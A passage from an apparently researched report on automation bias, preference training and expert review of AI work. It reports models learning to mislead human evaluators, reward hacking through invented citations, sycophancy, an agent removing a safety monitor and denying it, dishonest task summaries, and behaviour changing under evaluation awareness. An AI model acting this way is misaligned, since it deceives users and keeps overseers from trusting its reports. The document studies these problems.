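The fall in correct answers, from 27.5% to 9.2%, is also hard to explain if people used the AI's answers only when they had none of their own. About 18 of every 100 answers were wrong when they should have been right. Some people must have taken the AI's answer over one they remembered or could have worked out. The film questions are stronger evidence of this than the puzzles, because the chatbot's mistake on the puzzles was one that people often make by themselves.

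### Doctors with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

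According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, citing findings for and against each one, choosing the best diagnosis and proposing sensible next steps. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. If these averages cover all six cases, the drop on the three flawed ones was presumably larger.

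The doctors could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

The trial can't show whether AI training works. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, it had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial shows only that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from wrong AI advice. It also had no group working without AI, so it does not show that doctors with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

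The cockpit research gives a better idea of what training can do. Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. This makes some sense, because a person who has learned to distrust a machine's instructions can check an instruction when it arrives, but nothing prompts a check when the machine misses something. (A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested prompts of a different kind, in the form of warning cues.)

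Omission errors matter in medicine too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten readers in the British breast-screening service examined 60 sets of images with and without an AI's prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many cancers that the AI had missed, but the readers seem to have accepted the absence of a prompt as a kind of answer.

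### When deferring makes sense

These experiments planted far more errors than most users encounter. The chatbot was wrong on about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles, half of the cases for one group of doctors, and nearly all of the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues put the film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models were often right, but all three got the question about Monica's car wrong.

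If the AI made fewer errors and people caught the same share of them, people would accept fewer wrong answers. But it is unclear whether they would still accept about 80% of wrong advice when errors are rare. They would have better reason to trust the AI, so they might check less and catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Or they might catch a larger share, because a rare mistake might stand out more. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear in the same way when the AI is usually right.

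Following an AI may be the best policy if it is usually right. The NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared how people handled the same events with and without an automated aid. The aid led people to miss events that it failed to flag, but it modestly improved their performance on all the others. Whether it was worth having depended on how often it failed and how serious the failures were.

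Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, and their own figures support the point. If the chatbot is right on a share r of the puzzles, the average accuracy of people with access to it is

71.0r + 31.5(1 − r)

People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. If people with a chatbot behaved as they did in the experiment, it would improve their results on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold is this low because the puzzles were hard for people on their own. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, and people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the same behavior would have led them to solve 69%.

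Checking also takes time. Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds four out of five errors, and a wrong answer takes an hour to fix. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, checking saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 60 minutes, or about half a minute per answer, which is less time than the check takes. If half of the answers are wrong, the same check saves 24 minutes. Even at the lower error rate, the check is worth doing if a mistake takes a hundred hours to fix, because it then saves 48 minutes on average. A sensible person would therefore accept most answers about recipes without checking but check most answers about drug doses.

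Doctors can also defer too little to an AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors might have done better by copying its answers. The trial did not measure why they gained so little, but they may have prompted the model poorly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

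The argument for deferring assumes that people have some idea of how often the AI is right about the question at hand, but the participants in these experiments had little information about that. Someone who has had good answers from chatbots about history and cooking has little reason to expect wrong ones about an animated turtle. Given what the participants knew, following the advice may have been reasonable, even though it replaced most of their correct answers with wrong ones. An AI's accuracy can vary a great deal between questions that look equally easy to the user, and a good overall record does not reveal this variation.

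People with AI were much surer of their answers than people without it, even though a person relying on an adviser with an unknown record should remain somewhat unsure. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people using the chatbot were about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. They were still more likely to be right on the answers they felt surer about. Participants who received feedback could learn within a few puzzles that the chatbot was unreliable, but they still followed most of its wrong advice.

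People may accept wrong advice from other people too. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice harmed doctors' diagnoses to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. However, Marcoccia and colleagues note that in older research on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even when moving further would have made them more accurate. That research often dealt with averaging estimates, and a person who has no idea what Monica drives has no estimate to average with the AI's answer.

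### Who resists

Some people avoid wrong advice by hardly using the AI, but they also miss its correct answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiment on time pressure, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy was about the same whether it would have been right or wrong. Without a time limit, they solved 51.5% of the puzzles, while the heavier users solved 80.0% when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%. Avoiding the chatbot worked about as well as using it when it was wrong half the time, but would work poorly with a chatbot that was nearly always right.

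Among people who consulted the chatbot, trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following wrong advice. In the first experiment, each standard deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow it. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and were more accurate when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, both groups were better than average at resisting wrong advice. But when the time-pressure experiment was analyzed separately, only trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

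Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on habit than on the particular answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot gave everyone three right and three wrong answers. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every time and others never did. This depended mainly on their existing attitudes toward chatbots, including how much they trusted them, and not on the properties of the answer.

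Participants who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the study's chatbot was wrong, which is modest evidence that understanding the technology helps. But Yazan and colleagues did not assign people to learn about chatbots, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The chatbot's manner also had an effect, as the half of participants who used a warm, friendly version agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who used a neutral one.

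Expertise in the subject gives some protection. In a study that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% otherwise. Readers with moderate experience managed 24.8% instead of 81.3%, and the most experienced managed 45.5% instead of 82.3%. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions did not mislead them, so their ordinary accuracy did little to show which readers would resist a wrong suggestion.

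## Does training push models towards work that merely looks right?

Preference training makes a model better at producing work that raters score highly. Raters can judge only what they notice in the time they have, so some of the model's improvement is in correctness and some is only in looking correct. How well raters can tell good work from bad mostly determines how much of the improvement is real.

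### How preference training works

Developers start with a pretrained model and usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Then they collect judgments from raters, who see a request with two answers and pick the better one. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can type a question, read answers from two models and vote. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that such votes often come from untrained, anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on each.

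Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than its rival wins 73% of the time. Once the reward model predicts the votes well, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times without any human reading the answers.

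Experts with unlimited time could judge whether each answer is correct, but they cost too much. Ordinary raters judge the answers instead, and the reward model learns to predict their ratings. If the raters like confident answers, the reward model learns to score those answers highly. Wen and colleagues cite research showing that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering.

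An answer with footnotes, for example, looks sourced whether or not the sources exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that the difference shows only when someone checks, a laborious step that preference training skips. ("Reward hacking" means scoring well on a proxy while doing worse on the real goal.) A rater who likes footnotes but never checks them rewards real and invented ones equally.

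### Picking the best of 16 drafts

A small calculation shows how much quality is lost when raters care about polish. Suppose that the quality and polish of a model's drafts vary independently, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rater gives each draft the score

rating = quality + w × polish

where w is the weight on polish. The model writes 16 drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. Preference training changes the model itself instead of choosing among its drafts, but it pushes in the same direction.

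If w is 2, the ratings have a standard deviation of √(1 + w²) = √5, or about 2.24. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft's rating is on average about 3.95 points above the mean. Quality accounts for one fifth of the variance in ratings, so it contributes one fifth of that lead, or 0.79 points. The other 3.16 points come from polish, and since polish counts double, the winner's polish is on average 1.58 standard deviations above the mean.

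| Weight on polish (w) | Average gain in quality | Average gain in polish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.71 |
| Rater sees only polish | 0 | 1.77 |

At w = 2, a developer who looked only at the ratings would see the winner score almost four points above an average draft, but less than one point of that gain is due to better quality. About one winner in five is still below average in quality.

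Selection also changes what the bad drafts look like. A winner with a rating of 3.95 must have a polish of about 1.5 if its quality is a standard deviation above average, but about 2.5 if its quality is a standard deviation below. A reviewer who receives only winners will see fewer bad drafts than before, but may catch a smaller share of them, because the bad ones will tend to be the most polished.

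Quality can't fall in this model, however large w is. It can fall if polish competes with quality for effort, for instance because an answer has a fixed length and every reassuring sentence takes the place of a useful one. Let ρ be the correlation between quality and polish. The winner's average quality is then

1.77 × (1 + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

This is negative when ρ is below −1/w, or −0.5 when w is 2. With a correlation of −0.7, picking the best-rated draft lowers quality by about half a standard deviation and raises polish by about one and a half. Wen and colleagues describe a similar real case. A 2023 model whose reward came from upvotes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, learned to write long answers of lower quality.

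### Wrong answers that are harder to reject

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch, using small models that are now several generations old. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after preference training.

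One version of the reading task used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

In all three setups, people approved the model's work more often after training, but the work was hardly more correct. The catch rates below cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

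| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

In the first setup, the student evaluators' verdicts on programs written after the model's training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The students do not seem to have been careless, since they spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

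Before training, the model's answers sometimes supported one option at the start and the other by the end. After training, its wrong answers supported the same option throughout, sometimes with invented statistics. Training therefore removed the contradictions that most often alerted readers in Si's experiment. It also made wrong programs more tangled and harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's tests.

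Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from training itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll meant to build on this work but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

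They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that most of the improvement came from giving the models the full passage.

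This replication covers only one of the three setups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They found milder problems in the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But they did not retrain that model, so their work casts less doubt on its result than on the others. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators don't have full information either.

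That reply has some merit, since many raters won't read a long source before voting. But even hurried raters usually know something about quality, whereas a reward model that never sees the passage matches the last row of the drafts table, where the rating contains none of that information. The drop in catch rates is therefore good evidence of what happens when the judge can't check the work, but weak evidence about normal preference training. When the judge could check the work, the same kind of training made the model more accurate.

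When a model games a crude automatic score, a person can usually see it straight away. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that was trained to score well on word overlap with reference summaries and produced barely readable text. A model that has learned to satisfy human raters is harder to catch with spot checks, because the developer doing the checking is also a human with limited time.

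### Sycophancy

Raters can tell without any research whether an answer agrees with them. A model is called "sycophantic" when it tends to agree with, flatter or validate its user too much. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and traced it partly to the preference data. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) describes the study as the most comprehensive to date, with tasks ranging from factual questions to ethical reasoning.

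Training on users' votes can turn a model's check into a formality. Suppose the manager with the supplier contract asks a model whether her plan to sign it is sound. She will probably prefer a yes to a list of objections, at least at first. If thousands of users vote that way, training on their votes will make the model more likely to say yes.

OpenAI has had this problem in a released product. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which it believed had weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen's experiment, but they accept that training on users' feedback has created incentives to mislead in real products. They think training on feedback from paid annotators, who have no stake in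 the answer, may have a different effect.

The problem has persisted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. The 49% is a relative increase, so if people would approve of 40 actions in a hundred, a model that followed the average would approve of about 60.

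In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and try to repair it, and more convinced that they were right. People also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, so a company that trained its models on user satisfaction would have trouble noticing the harm. The experiments were about personal conflicts, and flattery may please people less when they ask for help with a spreadsheet, especially if the totals have to match bank records.

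The comparison does not show how much of the sycophancy comes from preference training. Pretraining data also contains a lot of polite agreement. But the preference for agreeable answers is a reason to expect more sycophancy unless developers train against it.

### Training models to be easier to check

Training can also make a reviewer's job easier, most simply by teaching the model to admit doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. The improvement seems to have come from accepting fewer wrong answers, though people still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

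A hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model hedges everything, readers can't tell which answers to check, and those who respond by doubting everything will reject more good work too. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured could be used to decide when a model should hedge. But preference training may discourage models from expressing doubt, because raters who favor assertive answers in effect penalize it.

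A more ambitious approach is to reward solutions for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its working harder to follow. So they trained a strong model, the "prover", against a much weaker one, the "verifier", in repeated rounds:

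1. The verifier learns to predict whether a written solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

The sneaky prover keeps the verifier from relying on appearance. If a tidy layout is enough to convince the verifier, the sneaky prover will produce tidy wrong solutions, and in the next round the verifier has to learn to rely on other features. In terms of the drafts example, each round reduces the weight on polish.

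During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the only judge used in training was a small model. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same procedure can produce a model that is good at deceiving people. The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. The method also needs problems with known answers, at least to train the verifier. Grade-school maths has many of these, but a contract summary has no known answer to check it against.

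### Stated rules and actual conduct

Developers now publish rules against models seeking approval for its own sake. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should understand people's intentions, not merely interpret their instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty rules require a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and where it is uncertain. Another rule calls for work that people can rely on.

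Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities matter most, in cases its users did not anticipate. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, but leave the decision to the user. A model that followed this rule with the supplier contract would have a reason to mention clause 31 even though the manager asked only for a summary. Mowshowitz thinks many of the Spec's new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

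The revision also removes most of OpenAI's detailed guidance on style. Style should now adapt to what people prefer, but a model should not take a side just because it thinks the user wants to hear it. The distinction is sensible in principle, but a vote for an answer doesn't record whether the voter liked its style or liked being agreed with, so developers need another way to train for one without the other.

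Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are in a document it calls a constitution. Among its standards for professional work are doing careful work even if nobody will check it, and being honest about what one did and did not do. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists some of the properties that Anthropic tests. They include asserting only what the model believes to be true, expressing appropriate uncertainty and not creating false impressions through framing. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.)

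Companies acknowledge that their models do not yet fully follow these rules. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. She adds that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. When OpenAI tested compliance with an earlier version of the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover the whole Spec, not just honesty, and older models did worse partly because OpenAI had changed the Spec after training them.

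False reports of finished work matter most to someone who delegates a long task to an agent, because the agent's summary may be all they read. Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's article that takes its figures from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. These rates come from the developer's own test and do not measure how often either model misreports ordinary work. But an improvement that large is hard to attribute to chance, and it shows that training can overcome a preference for good-looking reports.

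Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task or to make up details of the material it was given. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, it more often follows a business's standing instructions to assert something it knows to be false.

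The model declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did when neither has access to sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same. A reviewer might still prefer Mythos 5 because it leaves fewer wrong answers to catch. Agents can also exaggerate in longer reports, and some of their research write-ups have overstated the results.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, internal evidence suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it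 thinks anyone is watching. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a low rate of false reports in an audit could mean that the model reports honestly, or that it does so only when it suspects an audit.

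## What do experts reject in work that passed the automatic tests?

Software tests are among the strictest automatic checks on a language model's work, because a program must return the expected values and fluent writing can't help it pass. Yet open-source maintainers who reviewed AI-written code that had passed its tests would have rejected about half of it. In research and freelance work, experts have rejected an even larger share of what AI agents submitted.

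### Half of the passing code

The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a report of a bug or missing feature that the project has since resolved. The model is given the issue and the old code, and writes a change, or "patch". An automatic grader then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the patch has not broken anything else.

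METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, examined whether the projects would want these patches (METR, 2026). It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

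The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged into their official code, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automatic grader's, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

So the maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. They mostly seem to have disagreed about finishing touches, since they judged the average merged patch to be about 90% of the way to acceptable. The conditions were also artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the automatic checks they normally rely on.

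Dividing by 68% gives the right answer only if maintainers never accept a patch that they should reject. Suppose they accept a share a of all the test-passing patches, including a share m of the unfit ones. If they accept fit patches 68% of the time, the share of patches that are fit is

(a − m) / (0.68 − m)

At a 34% acceptance rate for AI patches that passed the tests, the adjusted score is 50% if maintainers never accept a bad patch, 41% if they accept 10% of bad patches and 29% if they accept 20%. METR did not measure how often maintainers accept bad patches, so its estimate that about half of the passing patches are acceptable may be too high. But maintainers may have recognised some of the previously merged patches and accepted them for that reason. In that case, the 68% acceptance rate for those patches is too high, and the adjusted scores are too low.

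The maintainers rejected passing patches for three main reasons. Some patches were badly written, for instance long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others resolved the issue but broke code elsewhere that the tests did not cover. The most serious failures were patches that did not solve the reported problem at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the failures shifted towards poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on that. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

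METR also estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model succeeds at half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when the automatic grader judged its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. The estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone who plans work around time horizons.

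The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions, so it does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. There was weak evidence that the gap between the two scores was growing, but that evidence mostly disappeared when METR included only the models that were the best available when released.

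### Newer models and real projects

Agents that can revise their work do better. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) followed 33,596 changes that coding agents submitted to popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects merged 71.5% of the changes and closed 21.6% without merging, while the rest were still open. The merge rate ranged from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex.

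Nachuma and Zibran also read the discussion of 60 of these changes, 30 merged and 30 not. In all 30 merged cases, reviewers had given specific feedback and the agent had revised its work to match. Of the 30 that were not merged, ten failed because the maintainers disagreed with the design and seven because the work was incomplete. Only two failed mainly because the code was wrong or did not pass the project's automatic checks. The 71.5% is not directly comparable with METR's figure, because the people using these agents may have discarded bad changes instead of submitting them. Reviewers can also miss problems and merge a bad change.

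Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tested newer models against maintainers' written standards. Their company, Cognition, sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They listed the faults that would stop them from merging a patch, and a patch with any of these faults scores zero. Each task's author tested the grading by trying to get a deliberately wrong solution past it. The author also wrote a valid solution that differed from the standard one and made sure it passed.

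The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Lu and colleagues chose hard tasks, so these scores don't show whether the gap that METR found has narrowed. Programs, including a language model, applied the maintainers' criteria, so no maintainer judged the patches directly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an updated version that also gives a model zero if it looked up the solution online.

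### Tests that reject good work

Like a human reviewer, a test suite can reject good work as well as accept bad work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that METR used, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, but the engineers did not audit the other 362.

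Just over a third of the audited problems had tests that checked for details the task did not require. In one, the issue asked for a diagram tool to use notes in the code that give each variable's data type. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a patch that did the job but used a different name would crash them. Almost a fifth of the problems had tests for things the model was not asked to do. In one, the original programmer had resolved three issues at once, but the description given to the model covered only one. Models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

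A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers the original solution. The tests for one problem, from the Django web framework, required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not explicitly mention. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the developers had added this setting around version 4.1. A model that was better at programming but had never seen those notes might well have failed.

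OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete work could pass. AI agents helped with the audit, but the human engineers found more faults. Weak tests were the problem engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

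METR's maintainers found far less of this. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work among the patches for only one issue. Both results can be right, because OpenAI deliberately looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. Its engineers also asked whether the tests could reject a working patch, whereas METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge the patch, and many working patches don't meet that standard. METR's estimate is also uncertain because it covers only 27 issues, which were not randomly selected. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19%.

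Unfair tests make models look worse than they are, and weak tests make them look better. Even if these errors balance out in a benchmark score, a user can still get a wrong patch that passed the tests.

### Research papers with working code

Nobody can write a full set of tests for an open research question, because the tests would have to include the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade what the agents wrote. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model built to analyse tables is receiving a different kind of data than usual. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000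 of model use and extra credits for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Checking the papers' numbers against the experiments would have found little wrong, although a page count would have shown that both papers exceeded the nine-page limit.

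The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The experiments may all have been sound, but they did not support the conclusion. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, found its choices of method "bizarre" and the writing so full of hedges that it obscured what the agent had done.

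The agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of review. The experts may have added few new objections, but they knew which ones mattered. The AI reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. When a review criticised the basis of the work, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of running a better study. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

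The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months on a different approach to the same question, so they may have been harsh. Expert reviewers also often disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

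Both figures can describe the same result, though the second sounds much worse. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, each accepts about 12 papers that the other rejects, or roughly half its list. Two committees that each picked 25 papers at random would disagree on about 37. The experts therefore did better than chance, but they still disagreed on about two-thirds as many papers as random committees would.

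A single reviewer's verdict on a borderline paper is therefore weak evidence. But these papers were not borderline, and the two reviewers independently complained about the same things. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. Two research questions are still a small sample. The reviewers also found some minor results interesting, and both agents started with hypotheses similar to the authors'.

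### A score to beat

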